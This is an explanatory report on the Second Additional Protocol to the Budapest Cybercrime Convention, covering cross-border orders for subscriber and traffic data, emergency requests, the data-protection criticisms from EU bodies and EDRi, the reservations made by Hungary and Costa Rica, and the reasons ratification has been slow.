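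The deadlines start only when the other state has all the necessary information. It must then make "reasonable efforts" to serve the provider within 45 days, and order it to produce subscriber information within another 20 days or traffic data within another 45. If every deadline is met, subscriber information takes up to 65 days and traffic data up to 90, plus the time to send the result back "without undue delay". The drafters did not promise a result by a fixed date, because a provider may object or answer late.

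Under Article 8, the state receiving a request may refuse it on the same grounds as for mutual legal assistance under the Convention. These include harm to its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and grounds in its own law, such as a lack of dual criminality. The Council of Europe urges states to use these grounds with restraint. Article 8 reduces the paperwork and sets a timetable, so it should help most with requests that were slow but uncontroversial.

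### Emergencies

Articles 9 and 10 apply when there is a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety" of a person. Examples include a kidnapping, the ongoing sexual abuse of a child, and the hours after a terrorist attack when police need to know whether another is coming. An attack on a hospital's computers may also qualify, but an approaching trial date or the risk that evidence will soon disappear does not. The drafters set the threshold high because officials must handle emergency requests before other important cases, including ones that arrived earlier.

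Under Article 9, investigators can use the Convention's 24-hour contact points to ask for any specified data that a provider has already stored, including the content of messages. They don't have to prepare a request for mutual legal assistance first, and a state may choose to accept an oral request. Suppose kidnappers have been emailing a victim's family. The contact point in the family's country could call its counterpart in the provider's country, explain the danger and ask for the emails in the kidnappers' account.

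The counterpart may be able to contact the provider itself, or may need a judge's order. Its state decides whether the emergency is real and need not hand over the data, but it must quickly report its decision. It can also require the formal paperwork afterwards.

Article 10 speeds up mutual legal assistance. Each state must have someone from the responsible authority on call at all times, and both states must handle further questions quickly. A request under Article 10 takes more preparation than one under Article 9, but it can provide help other than data from a company, and courts may find it easier to authenticate the evidence. It may be as fast as an Article 9 request if the two central authorities already work closely together.

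Requests under Article 10 normally go from one central authority to another. A state can declare that it will also accept them through other channels, such as its 24-hour contact point, as long as its central authority gets a copy. Costa Rica gave instructions for copying its central authority into such requests when it ratified the protocol in April 2026, according to the Verdragenbank.

### Witnesses and joint teams

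Articles 11 and 12, on video hearings and joint investigation teams, are less novel. Many states already have treaties on these methods, including an agreement between the European Union and the United States. The protocol makes the methods available to parties that have no mutual assistance treaty or similar arrangement with each other. States that have one continue to use it unless they agree to apply the protocol's rules and their treaty allows this.

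Article 11 lets a prosecutor in one state question a witness or expert in another by video. The witness's state decides whether to permit the hearing and may set conditions, especially if the person is a suspect. The hearing follows the requesting state's procedure so that its courts can use the evidence, unless that procedure is incompatible with the law of the witness's state. If that law requires the witness to tell the truth, the witness's state must be able to punish a lie as it would in its own proceedings. This matters when the witness cannot be extradited, since many states do not extradite their own citizens.

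A joint investigation team under Article 12 lets authorities share evidence without a new request each time. If a team from states A and B needs to search a house in B, its members from B can ask their own colleagues to carry out the search under B's law, without A having to send a request for mutual legal assistance. The authorities agree in advance on the team's purpose, how long it will last, and how they may use the evidence. If they set no rules on use, they may use the evidence for the team's stated purpose, but they generally need the supplying authorities' consent to use it to investigate other crimes. Article 12 also allows states to work together on a single case without setting up a team, even if they already have a mutual assistance treaty.

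### From an email address to a name

Suppose a prosecutor in state A is investigating someone who sold tickets to a concert that did not exist. The seller used an email account from a provider in state B. The protocol is in force for both states, and neither has opted out of Article 7 or 8. State B does not ask for copies of direct orders.

The prosecutor first asks B, through the Convention's 24-hour network, to have the provider preserve the account data. The 60-day minimum may run out before she gets an answer, so she may need to ask for a longer period.

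She then sends the provider an order under Article 7. It identifies her office, the provider, the suspected offence and the information she wants: the account holder's name, address, phone number and payment details. It must also state the legal basis for the order, the penalties for the offence, and where and by when the provider should reply. She does not have to describe the evidence against the seller. She can write the order in a language the provider accepts for similar orders from B's own authorities, use another language it accepts, or attach a translation.

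If the provider co-operates, the prosecutor may have the name within days, and B's officials need not do anything. In this case, the provider does not answer, so she has to wait until the 30-day deadline she set has passed. If the provider had told her on the third day that it would not comply, she could have moved on immediately.

She now turns to Article 8. The protocol's drafters expected states to have a simple way to convert an unanswered direct order into an Article 8 request. She reuses most of the order, adds the facts of the case, explains why the information matters, and notes that she has already tried the provider. A's designated authority sends everything to B's.

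B checks the request and finds no reason to refuse. It has 45 days to serve the provider with an enforceable order, and the provider then has 20 days to produce the information. If everyone uses all the time available, she waits 95 days from when the provider received her first order, plus the time A needs to prepare the second request and B needs to send back the result.

The name may be false, as it often is in fraud cases. If it is, she could ask for traffic data showing which IP addresses the seller used and then ask an internet provider who had them at the time. If that provider is in a third state, her options depend on whether that state has also ratified the protocol. To read the seller's emails, she will need ordinary mutual legal assistance, because this is not an emergency and Articles 7 and 8 do not cover content.

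### The same case under the Convention alone

Without the protocol, the prosecutor could still ask the provider to help voluntarily. If it offers its services in A, she could also order the subscriber information under the Convention, although she might struggle to enforce the order against a company with no presence there. Otherwise, she would need mutual legal assistance. The Cybercrime Convention Committee described the typical procedure, which in her case would work like this:

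1. The prosecutor writes a request and sends it to A's central authority, usually in the justice ministry or the chief prosecutor's office.
2. The central authority checks the request, has it translated if necessary, and sends it to B's central authority.
3. B's central authority checks it against B's own legal requirements, and may also need a translation.
4. It forwards the request to a prosecutor or police agency in B, which applies for a court order.
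5. A court issues the order, and the prosecutor tells the police to obtain the data.
6. Officials in B compare the data with the request and send them back through the same official channels.

If the request is missing something, B may have to send it back to A. The prosecutor must also give B's authorities enough detail to satisfy B's law, even though she only wants a name.

Investigators can avoid this whole procedure by using Article 7. Article 8 keeps part of it, because officials in B still have to review the request and may need their own court to issue an order. But they must accept the request electronically, need less information than for a full request, and have deadlines to meet.

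Ninety-five days is much less than six to 24 months, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 95 days are the sum of deadlines in a treaty that no one has used, one of which requires only reasonable efforts, while the six to 24 months are what officials reported about a system in use. If the offices that handle Article 8 requests have as few staff as those that handled mutual legal assistance in 2014, they may miss the new deadlines. Article 7 is more certain to save time when a provider is willing to answer, because the request does not have to wait for an overworked office in B.

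### More tools for the same offences

The Second Protocol widens the Convention by adding tools for investigators. It adds no offences, because the parties concluded before drafting it that they did not need new ones. The tools apply as broadly as the Convention's own investigative powers, so a detective investigating a murder could use Article 7 to find out who owned an email account, as the prosecutor in the ticket case did.

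Racist and xenophobic offences under the First Protocol are a partial exception. Article 2 of the Second Protocol applies the tools to these offences between states that have ratified both protocols. The Council of Europe explains that a state outside the First Protocol has no obligation to apply the Second to them, even though the general rule on electronic evidence might seem to cover them.

Germany and the United States have both signed the Second Protocol, but only Germany is a party to the First. Because the United States is not, it would not have to use the Second Protocol's faster procedures to help Germany identify someone who denied the Holocaust online, even if both countries ratified the Second. It would have to use them in an ordinary fraud case, unless it had opted out or had grounds to refuse.

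## Which parts of the 2022 protocol are disputed?

Three European organisations have criticised the Second Protocol in detail. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data-protection authorities of the European Union's member states, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises the EU's institutions on laws that affect personal data. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of 45 organisations that campaigns for rights online. None of the three opposes cross-border investigations as such. In the EDPS's *International cooperation to fight crime should comply with EU law* (2022), the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, called investigating and prosecuting crime "a legitimate aim".

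These critics judge the protocol mainly by EU law, which allows personal data to go to another country only if the protection stays "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. International agreements also rank above ordinary EU legislation, so EDRi's *Ratification by EU Member States of the Second Additional Protocol* (2022) warns that the protocol may undermine safeguards in the General Data Protection Regulation. A government outside the EU could accept this analysis and still have no reason to object to the protocol.

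### Should a state check orders sent to its companies?

Article 7 allows authorities other than courts to send orders directly to service providers. The treaty text, reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), defines a competent authority as a "judicial, administrative or other law-enforcement authority" with the necessary power under national law. A police officer can therefore issue an order if national law allows it. The provider's government may never see the order unless it has asked to be involved.

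In comments on the draft, the EDPB (2021) objected that the EU's Court of Justice generally requires a court or an independent administrative body to approve access to communications data beforehand, except in urgent cases. It wanted judicial authorities in the provider's state involved as early as possible, and saw their involvement as essential to preserving dual criminality. An Article 7 order names the offence but does not describe the facts, so the provider can rarely tell whether the act would be a crime in its own state.

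EDRi added that a state's criminal procedure may give special protection to lawyers, journalists and whistleblowers. A foreign investigator may not know about these rules, and a provider may not know that a customer is a journalist.

The drafters replied in the explanatory report that the provider's state can ask to see each order and stop the disclosure, and that the investigators' state cannot enforce the order on its own. Providers already disclose some data voluntarily, but *The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024), from Eurojust, the EU's agency for co-operation between prosecutors, notes concerns about when they may do so. Article 7 would give them a clear legal basis.

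The right to receive a copy offers limited protection because the protocol requires only that the copy be "simultaneous", so a quick provider could hand over the data before an official had read the order. EDRi therefore argued that EU states must make providers wait until the authorities have decided whether to object. The Council of Europe accepts that the protocol lets a state impose a waiting period, so the dispute is over whether states should have to impose one.

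### Does subscriber information need a judge?

The drafters considered subscriber information less intrusive than other data because it does not allow precise conclusions about a person's private life and daily habits. The comparison is reasonable and fits a typical fraud case, but it fits less well when the customer's identity is the sensitive information, because the name on an account is enough to expose an anonymous whistleblower.

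A more technical dispute is whether IP addresses count as subscriber information or traffic data. Subscriber information can include the IP address a customer used to open an account, the latest one used to log on, or those used at a specific time. Some states treat these addresses as traffic data because they relate to the transmission of a communication.

In a letter to the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, the EDPB (2022) said that EU law may treat dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers assign temporarily, as traffic data. This label matters because the Court of Justice had held that authorities may get retained traffic data only to fight serious crime, and only after a court or independent body has reviewed the request. The EDPB therefore recommended that EU states exclude certain "access numbers", such as these addresses, from Article 7. The EDPS gave the same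 advice, saying that foreign investigators should send such requests to a state's authorities rather than its companies. The European Commission had proposed that EU states not make this exclusion.

EDRi read the Court's rulings more broadly, applying the requirement of prior review to personal data stored by private companies, so even a request for a billing address would need it. It also cited the *Prokuratuur* ruling to argue that a prosecutor is not independent enough to carry out the review. In its letter, the EDPB applied the strict rule to traffic data, which leaves more room for direct orders that ask only for a name or address. It still wanted a judicial or other independent authority in the provider's state to receive copies of the orders.

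Requests for domain-name records under Article 6 raise a similar issue, but the article has no procedure for notifying the company's state. The drafters justified this on the grounds that answering is voluntary and the records are only basic contact details. EDRi replied that a state should not leave the protection of fundamental rights to companies, which have neither the mandate nor the capacity to examine every request. The EDPS suggested that the text offers a possible solution, because it lets national law set "reasonable conditions" on disclosure. EDRi doubted that a state could use this wording to involve its own authorities without placing a heavy burden on companies.

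### What happens to personal data after a transfer?

Under Article 14, authorities that receive personal data must not use it for an incompatible purpose, keep it longer than necessary, or pass it to another country without prior permission. People can ask to see and correct their data, subject to restrictions, and each state must have independent oversight and effective remedies. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 62*, the EDPS counted a dedicated article on personal data among the protocol's positive features.

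The main dispute concerns paragraph 1.d, which obliges each state to treat these safeguards as meeting its own legal requirements for sending data abroad. A state that considers the safeguards too weak can refuse a transfer on data-protection grounds only by using the protocol's procedure for suspending transfers.

The EDPB described this as a "presumption" that the protocol is compatible with EU law. It wanted the sending state to be able to demand further safeguards or refuse the transfer. EDRi compared the protocol with the EU's usual methods, under which the EU examines a country's law before declaring its data protection adequate, and a company that relies on standard contract clauses must check the law at the destination. EDRi found that the protocol gave no one a similar duty, although some parties to the Convention had no data-protection law. It called this lack of accountability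 and assessment the protocol's main deficiency.

The drafters wanted providers and governments to know in advance that a transfer would be lawful. They also needed rules that suited countries outside both the EU's and the Council of Europe's data-protection systems. If every state could add its own general conditions, investigators would face different rules for each country.

A country with no suitable law would have to adopt rules that satisfy Article 14, but the protocol does not require anyone to check that it has done so before transfers begin. The parties must assess one another's implementation periodically, which partly answers EDRi's criticism. But their review of Article 14 starts only once ten states have agreed to be bound, and four had done so by early October 2026.

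The article bans further use for an "incompatible purpose" without defining the term. The drafters suggested considering how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how the new use would affect the person, and what that person could reasonably expect. They gave disclosure to private litigants and the news media as examples of uses that could be compatible. EDRi thought this too open-ended to withstand review by the Court of Justice, which had found parts of a planned EU–Canada agreement on airline passenger data "too vague and general". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed that further use should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

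The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wanted people to generally be able to see their data free of charge, but the protocol allows charges that are "reasonable and not excessive". The EDPB also wanted the text to make clear that anyone affected could use a state's remedies. This matters most outside Europe, where a person may be unable to turn to the European Court of Human Rights.

Under the explanatory report, several public bodies can share oversight of data protection, and a state may not refuse to send data just because the other state has no specialised authority. The EDPB argued that a state with no independent supervisory authority would be in serious breach, which would justify suspending transfers. The two positions are compatible if the shared oversight is independent, unless the EDPB would accept only a single specialised authority of the kind that EU states have.

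### Using another agreement in place of Article 14

Two states can replace most of Article 14 with another agreement. This happens automatically if they already share a comprehensive data-protection agreement that covers criminal investigations and provides that transfers under it comply with both sides' laws. The drafters gave as examples the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection convention (Convention 108+) and the EU-US Umbrella Agreement.

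Two states without such an agreement can choose another agreement or arrangement, but the protocol does not require it to protect people as well as Article 14 does. The EDPB had asked for a rule that any substitute must provide at least as much protection.

The drafters wanted to give states flexibility, but a substitute that the two states choose for themselves does not automatically count as meeting their data-protection laws. Article 14 and the comprehensive agreements do, while for a substitute the states would have to agree on this separately. The drafters also encouraged the states, without requiring them, to tell the public which agreement applied, because providers and their customers could not otherwise know which rules governed the data.

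The Umbrella Agreement matters because so many providers are American and US authorities also investigate people who use European services. According to Lexxion, the EDPS regretted that the agreement would apply to transfers from the EU to the United States under the protocol. The EDPS asked for clarification of how the two agreements would work together.

### How hard is it to suspend transfers?

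A state can suspend transfers to another if it has "substantial evidence" of a systematic or material breach of Article 14, or of an imminent material breach. It must normally give reasonable notice and try to resolve the dispute through consultation first. If the breach poses a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, or of substantial harm to their reputation or finances, the state can suspend transfers at once and consult afterwards.

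EDRi objected that a "systematic or material breach" is a high threshold and that the consultations take place between governments. A national data-protection authority is supposed to be independent, but it would need its own government's agreement to stop transfers under the protocol. It might also struggle to collect evidence of a breach, because the protocol does not provide for cross-border co-operation between data-protection authorities. The EDPB recommended that the authorities set up such co-operation themselves, as the explanatory report encourages.

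The emergency exception addresses part of the objection, since it would help if a foreign police force had leaked witnesses' addresses. It would be less useful against a slow failure, such as a state keeping everyone's data for too long, because no single person may face a large enough risk. A government may also hesitate to suspend transfers because the other state can retaliate if it has substantial evidence that the suspension broke the rules.

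### Safeguards left to national law

Article 13, the general provision on safeguards, requires each state to apply the protocol subject to the conditions in its own law, which must protect human rights adequately. It does not specify when a judge must approve an order or how serious a crime must be to justify one.

The EDPB asked the drafters to write the principle of proportionality into the article. PACE made the same request, although it thought the draft "in principle strikes a reasonable balance". The drafters did not make the change.

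The drafters answered that Article 13 refers to Article 15 of the Convention, which already requires proportionality. The explanatory report adds that each state must apply proportionality "in accordance with relevant principles of its domestic law". In Europe, these principles come largely from the European Convention on Human Rights. Elsewhere, a state might rely on rules that evidence must be relevant and orders must not be too broad.

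Article 13's failure to mention proportionality may therefore make little practical difference, since states would still interpret the term for themselves if it were included. The EDPB was more concerned that people's protection varies depending on which states are involved. It noted that all the parties to the Convention had accepted the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, but several had not joined the European human rights convention or the Council of Europe's data-protection convention. Someone who believes that a state has misused the protocol can eventually complain to the court in Strasbourg only if that state is a member of the Council of Europe.

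### How much say did civil society have?

EDRi took part in all six rounds of the T-CY's consultations on the draft. It complained that the drafters did not adopt the changes civil society proposed. The EDPB also found that the final text did not reflect many of its own recommendations.

The rules on personal data came last. The T-CY published its first complete draft on 14 April 2021 and asked for comments by 2 May, according to Agence Europe's news report *Publication of full draft text of Second Additional Protocol to Budapest Convention* (2021). This was the first time outsiders could comment on the text of Articles 13 and 14. The EDPB deplored the timetable of about three weeks and said it could offer only a preliminary view. The T-CY held an online meeting with stakeholders on 6 May and approved the protocol on 28 May.

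The consultation draft also came without the explanatory text on Article 14. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2021) notes that parts of the explanatory report were still unfinished. This hindered outside review because some of the most disputed material is in that report. Article 14 itself, for example, does not mention private litigants or the news media. The drafters consulted for years on the investigative tools, but they gave outsiders much less opportunity to influence the data-protection rules.

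EDRi's *New Cybercrime Protocol* (2021) describes a joint letter that EDRi organised in this last round with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. The two groups had earlier made a submission, which the Council of Europe published, with the Danish group IT-Pol and the Electronic Privacy Information Center in the United States. They asked that states publish how many cross-border orders they approved and rejected and how many people these affected, and that providers receive all the information needed to review and oppose an order.

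The result fell well short of this. Providers do not learn the facts of the case. The explanatory report says that a request for secrecy should not stop a provider from publishing the total number of orders it receives, but the protocol does not require states to publish such figures.

### What can a state opt out of?

The protocol allows only four reservations. A state may exclude Article 7 entirely, exclude certain access numbers from it, or exclude traffic data from Article 8. The fourth is for federal states whose constitutions limit what the central government can require of their regions. If a federal state uses this reservation, other parties may stop their providers from answering direct orders from its regional authorities, unless the federal state has given notice that the region applies the protocol's obligations.

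As with a full exclusion of Article 7, a state that excludes access numbers cannot ask companies elsewhere for them directly.

A state that keeps Article 7 can still control how foreign authorities use it:

- **Who issues orders.** It can declare that orders to its providers must come from, or be supervised by, a prosecutor, another judicial authority or another independent body. It must then accept orders from any of these, so it cannot insist on a judge.
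- **Notice.** It can require notice of every order or only of some.
- **Consultation.** It can require providers to consult its authorities first, but not on every order, because the drafters thought that would cause too much delay.
- **Providers first.** It can insist that investigators normally try the provider before asking the government to enforce an order under Article 8.

A state can introduce or drop a notice requirement at any time, but it must make any reservation when it signs or ratifies. It therefore cannot exclude Article 7 after joining, even if it finds that direct orders work badly. For this reason, EDRi urged the European Parliament in April 2022 to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion before EU states ratified.

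The EU's governments chose to use the protocol's options for reservations, declarations and notifications. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising Member States to sign* (2022) describes the protocol's data-protection safeguards as appropriate, but also states that a number of these options are "necessary to ensure compatibility" with EU law and policies. Member states had to make the reservations, declarations and notifications listed in its annex by the time they ratified. The EU authorised ratification on 14 February 2023, and Wahl (2023), in *Council Frames Ratification of CoE E-evidence Treaty by EU Member States*, notes that the annex to that decision also contains such a list.

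The protocol allows no reservations to Articles 6, 13 or 14. States can therefore use opt-outs to settle much of the dispute about direct orders, but not the dispute about what happens to the data. A government that finds Article 14 too weak can make a stronger agreement with any willing country. Otherwise, it must accept the article or stay out of the protocol.

### Hungary and Costa Rica

The two most recent ratifications, by Hungary on 5 February 2026 and Costa Rica on 15 April, show how states use these options. The Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* contains both states' statements.

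| Choice under Article 7 | Hungary | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the whole article | No | No |
| Exclude certain access numbers | No | No |
| Require supervised orders | Yes | Yes |
| Require notice | In every case | In every case |
| Authority that receives notice | Office of the Prosecutor General | Public Prosecution |
| Require prior consultation by the provider | No statement | May require it in identified circumstances |
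| Require investigators to try the provider first | Yes, unless they have a reasonable explanation | Yes, unless they have a reasonable explanation |

If the email provider in the ticket-fraud case were in Hungary, the prosecutor could still send her order straight to the company, because Hungary accepts orders from prosecutors, though not from police officers acting without supervision. She would have to send a copy to Hungary's Prosecutor General at the same time, with a summary of the facts, in a language that Hungary accepts. Without this notice requirement, she would not have to describe the facts to anyone at this stage.

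She does not need the Prosecutor General's approval. If that office does not object, the provider can answer without an order from a Hungarian court. She may still have the name within days, unless Hungarian law makes the provider wait. The 30-day reply period keeps running while officials consider the case, because the drafters meant it to cover notice and consultation too.

If Hungary's Prosecutor General stops the disclosure, the office must promptly tell the requesting authority why. That authority can then try Article 8, but the same office handles those requests and may refuse again for the same reason.

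The direct route therefore keeps most of its speed but no longer bypasses the provider's government. Investigators have more paperwork, and an official can block any order. The delay will depend on whether the prosecutors' offices examine every notice closely or only the unusual ones. The protocol is not yet in force, so neither country has had to handle such a notice.

Hungary and Costa Rica have tightened control over direct orders, but both have declared that they want investigators to try such orders before turning to Article 8. The drafters expected states to make this declaration if they thought direct orders would be faster and would reduce the number of formal requests.

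These choices meet only some of the critics' demands. The EDPB had welcomed plans for EU states to require supervised orders and notice, and Hungary requires both. The EDPB also wanted a judicial or other independent authority to receive the notices, but Hungary chose its chief prosecutor's office. Under EDRi's reading of EU case law, a prosecutor does not qualify. The EDPB and the EDPS had also advised excluding access numbers, but Hungary did not, and it can no longer do so.

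Costa Rica is outside the EU and did not have to follow its list, but it made nearly the same choices. This suggests that governments elsewhere may also want to see foreign orders sent to their companies, although one country is little evidence of a trend.

Hungary and Costa Rica differ more on personal data. A foreign authority that suffers a serious leak of data it got directly from a company must notify Hungary's data-protection authority if the company is Hungarian, or Costa Rica's Public Prosecution if it is Costa Rican. In both countries, prosecutors decide whether the foreign authority may pass such data to a third state.

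### Consultations since 2024

The T-CY's secretariat has continued to consult critics and companies about how to implement the protocol. The Council of Europe records meetings with civil society and service providers in December 2024, in November 2025 and in Strasbourg on 2 June 2026. CyberSPEX, a joint project of the Council of Europe and the EU, supported the June meeting and in September 2026 trained staff of Hungary's General Prosecutor's Office, which will receive copies of direct orders.

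These meetings cannot easily change the text, because every party to the protocol would have to accept an amendment. But they can influence choices the protocol leaves to governments, such as whether a provider must wait after its state receives notice and which cases officials examine closely.

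## How many states have joined each protocol, and why so few?

Of the Convention's 84 parties, 38 have joined the First Protocol and four have ratified the Second. The Second Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and Hungary and Costa Rica brought it to four in early 2026.

| Status at the end of November 2026 | Convention | First Protocol | Second Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 28 January 2003 | 12 May 2022 |
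| Fifth ratification | March 2004 | 14 November 2005 | None yet |
| Time from opening to fifth ratification | About 2 years 4 months | 2 years 9 months | More than 4 years 6 months so far |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | 1 March 2006 | Not in force |
| States that have ratified or acceded | 84 | 38 | 4 |
| Of these, outside the Council of Europe | 39 | 5 | 2 |
| States that have signed but not ratified | 2 | 9 | 48 |
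| Share of signatories that have ratified | 96% | 79% | 8% |
| Share of the Convention's parties that have joined | – | 45% | 5% |

The protocol figures are as of 2 June and come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Council's monthly lists of treaty changes for September, October and November, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), show Seychelles and Kazakhstan joining the Convention but no change to either protocol. The Council's page on the Second Protocol still listed four ratifications on 19 November.

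If a fifth state ratifies the Second Protocol in December 2026, the protocol will enter into force for all five states on 1 April 2027, after the usual three-month wait.

The Convention is also growing faster than its protocols. It had 78 parties on 1 June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), and has gained six since. None of the six has signed or joined either protocol. The First Protocol gained only Malta in that time, so the share of Convention parties that belong to it fell from 47% to 45%.

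### How fast did states ratify?

The First Protocol opened for signature 17 months before the Convention entered into force, which Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* dates to 1 July 2004. A state could ratify the protocol only if it had already ratified the Convention or did so at the same time, so few states were eligible at first.

The treaty database of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the date of every signature and ratification of the First Protocol. Slovenia was the first state to ratify, in September 2004, and North Macedonia was the fifth, in November 2005.

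The Second Protocol had a much better start. When it opened for signature in May 2022, the Convention had been in force for almost 18 years and dozens of parties could have ratified straight away. Twenty-two states signed on the first day. Eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, dates Serbia's ratification to 9 February 2023 and Japan's to 10 August 2023. No other state ratified for the next two and a half years.

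The Second Protocol has 52 signatures and four ratifications. At the same age, the First Protocol had 31 signatures and 11 ratifications, so governments have been quicker to sign the Second but much slower to ratify it.

States have been slower to ratify the Second Protocol than the First, even when measured from the date they signed. Of the 42 states that signed the First Protocol, 19 ratified it within four and a half years of signing. Of the 24 that signed the Second in May and June 2022, only Serbia, Japan and Costa Rica have ratified it.

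Even so, the First Protocol's record suggests that many signatories may yet ratify the Second. Malta signed the First Protocol on its opening day and ratified it in June 2025, more than 22 years later. Sweden took 18 years and Iceland 19. Norway, by contrast, signed and ratified it on the same day in 2008.

### Who is missing?

Of the 45 Council of Europe members that are parties to the Convention, 33 have joined the First Protocol, but only five of the 39 other parties have: Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal. Benin and Rwanda each acceded to the Convention and the First Protocol on the same day, so a new party can easily join both at once. But of the 16 states that have acceded to the Convention since December 2023, only those two did so.

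The United States, Japan, Australia, Brazil and Israel have never signed the First Protocol. Six members of the Council of Europe have never signed it either: Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland and the United Kingdom.

Nine more states have signed but not ratified it. Belgium and Estonia signed on the opening day, Austria two days later and Switzerland that October. Canada followed in 2005, South Africa and Liechtenstein in 2008, Italy in 2011 and Türkiye in 2016. South Africa would have to ratify the Convention before the protocol or at the same time.

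The Second Protocol has attracted more interest outside Europe. Seventeen of the Convention's 39 parties from outside the Council have signed it, including Argentina, Chile, Ghana, Morocco and Sri Lanka. The 48 states that have signed but not ratified it include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Another 32 parties to the Convention have not signed the Second Protocol. They include Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland and Türkiye, as well as four EU members: Cyprus, Denmark, Poland and Slovakia. Ireland cannot ratify the Protocol yet because it has signed but not ratified the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* shows Ireland as the only Council member still outside the Convention.

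Ireland's absence matters despite the country's small size, because several of the largest American internet companies have their European headquarters there. Investigators cannot send Article 7 orders to those companies' main American offices until the United States ratifies, or to their European headquarters until Ireland does.

Serbia is the only state that has ratified both protocols. Hungary, Japan and Costa Rica have ratified the Second without signing the First, so a state that stays out of one protocol may still want the other.

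### Does free speech explain the First Protocol's absentees?

Official documents directly support two explanations for why so few states have joined. The United States objected to the First Protocol on free-speech grounds, and the Second Protocol requires changes to national law. The other explanations are mainly inferred from which states have joined and when.

The United States refused to join the First Protocol but signed the Second, which creates no speech offences, on the day it opened for signature. This fits the explanation that free-speech concerns discouraged joining the First.

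Free speech is a weaker explanation for most of the other states that have not joined. Austria and Belgium signed the First Protocol within days of its opening and already ban Holocaust denial, yet neither has ratified it. The United Kingdom has no specific ban on Holocaust denial, but it could remove this most obvious objection by opting out of the article on denial, as Norway partly did. British governments may have other objections.

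Japan and Australia may share some of the American concern, and states outside Europe may see little use in a protocol whose drafters relied heavily on European human rights law. The membership figures fit both explanations but are not enough to determine which mattered to a particular government.

Some states may also have taken longer to ratify the First Protocol because they needed new criminal laws. This cannot explain every long delay, since a state that already punishes most of the acts the protocol covers has little to change.

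### How much new law does the Second Protocol need?

A state may need new rules on foreign orders, emergency requests and personal data before it ratifies the Second Protocol. Some states will already have most of these rules, while others will have to amend several laws.

Many governments were still doing this work in late 2025, three and a half years after the protocol opened. For a meeting that November, the T-CY invited its members to explain what amendments they intended to make to implement Article 8. The agenda, included in the Council of Europe's *Report on the 33rd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025), also covered which authorities would send and receive orders and how a state would give effect to an order from abroad.

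Between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with the protocol since it opened, according to *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, an article from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. This is good evidence that many signatories are preparing to ratify, but weaker evidence that they are close to doing so, because reforms can take years.

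Of the four states that have ratified, Serbia took nine months from signature, Japan 15 months, Hungary two years and seven months, and Costa Rica three years and ten months. Legislation can therefore explain a delay of a few years, but a government that gives the work priority can sometimes finish much sooner.

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office presented the protocol to Parliament in July 2022, and the government signed it that November. Four years later, the UK has still not ratified it. Presenting the text to Parliament early evidently did not lead to prompt ratification, but it is unclear from this alone whether the delay comes from legislation, policy or a lack of parliamentary time.

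### Do other agreements make the protocol less useful?

In 2023 the EU adopted its own rules on electronic evidence, which allow an authority in one member state to order data directly from a provider's office or legal representative in another. These orders can cover the content of messages, unlike orders under Article 7 of the Second Protocol. Non-EU companies that offer services in the EU must have an office or representative there to receive them. A French prosecutor may therefore be able to get data from an American company through the EU's rules, whether or not France or the United States has ratified the Second Protocol.

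This gives EU governments a plausible reason not to hurry. Their justice ministries have also had to prepare for two overlapping systems, perhaps with the same staff. But neither is a documented reason for any government's delay.

The membership figures give the explanation little support. Of the EU's 27 members, 22 have signed the Second Protocol, and one of those 22 (5%) has ratified it. Outside the EU, three of 30 signatories (10%) have ratified it. The EU rate is lower, as expected, but one more EU ratification would almost remove the difference.

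EU rules do not fully explain why so few states have ratified, because 27 of the 48 states that have signed but not ratified are outside the EU, and its rules do not help their investigators. Denmark also fits this explanation poorly. It does not take part in the EU regulation on evidence orders, so it should need the protocol more than its neighbours do, yet it has not signed.

European institutions treat the protocol and the EU's rules as complementary. The Council of Europe reports that 150 Italian judges and prosecutors took a course covering both in Milan in autumn 2026. The protocol would give European investigators partners outside the EU, which the EU's rules cannot do.

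Some states, including the United Kingdom and Australia, have an alternative in agreements with the United States that let each side's investigators order data directly from the other's companies. These agreements also cover the content of messages, and most of the big providers are based in the United States.

Australia has not signed the Second Protocol and the United Kingdom has not ratified it, which fits the idea that an agreement with the United States reduces a state's interest in the protocol. The British case is less clear because the United Kingdom signed the protocol in November 2022, a month after its agreement with the United States took effect, so it must still have seen some value in the protocol. Most of the signatories have no such agreement, so the explanation can cover only a few states.

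### Low priority and waiting for others

A government that signs a protocol has no deadline for ratifying it. An invitation to accede to the Convention lapses after five years, as the Council of Europe reminded states in November 2025, but a party to the Convention can join either protocol at any time, so a government can postpone ratification without losing the chance to join later.

Signing is also much easier to arrange than ratification, because a government can sign at a ceremony but may need new laws before it can ratify. Governments made 31 of the 52 signatures on three days, one each in May 2022, when the protocol opened for signature, November 2022 and June 2023. The most recent signatory is Bosnia and Herzegovina, which signed during a T-CY meeting in November 2025.

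The officials who attend the T-CY seem interested. Seventy-five parties were represented at its November 2025 meeting and 67 at the one the following June. But these officials are mostly cybercrime specialists and do not control their parliaments' timetables. It is therefore reasonable to infer low political priority from the long delays, especially for the First Protocol, but this explanation is hard to test because almost any delay would fit it.

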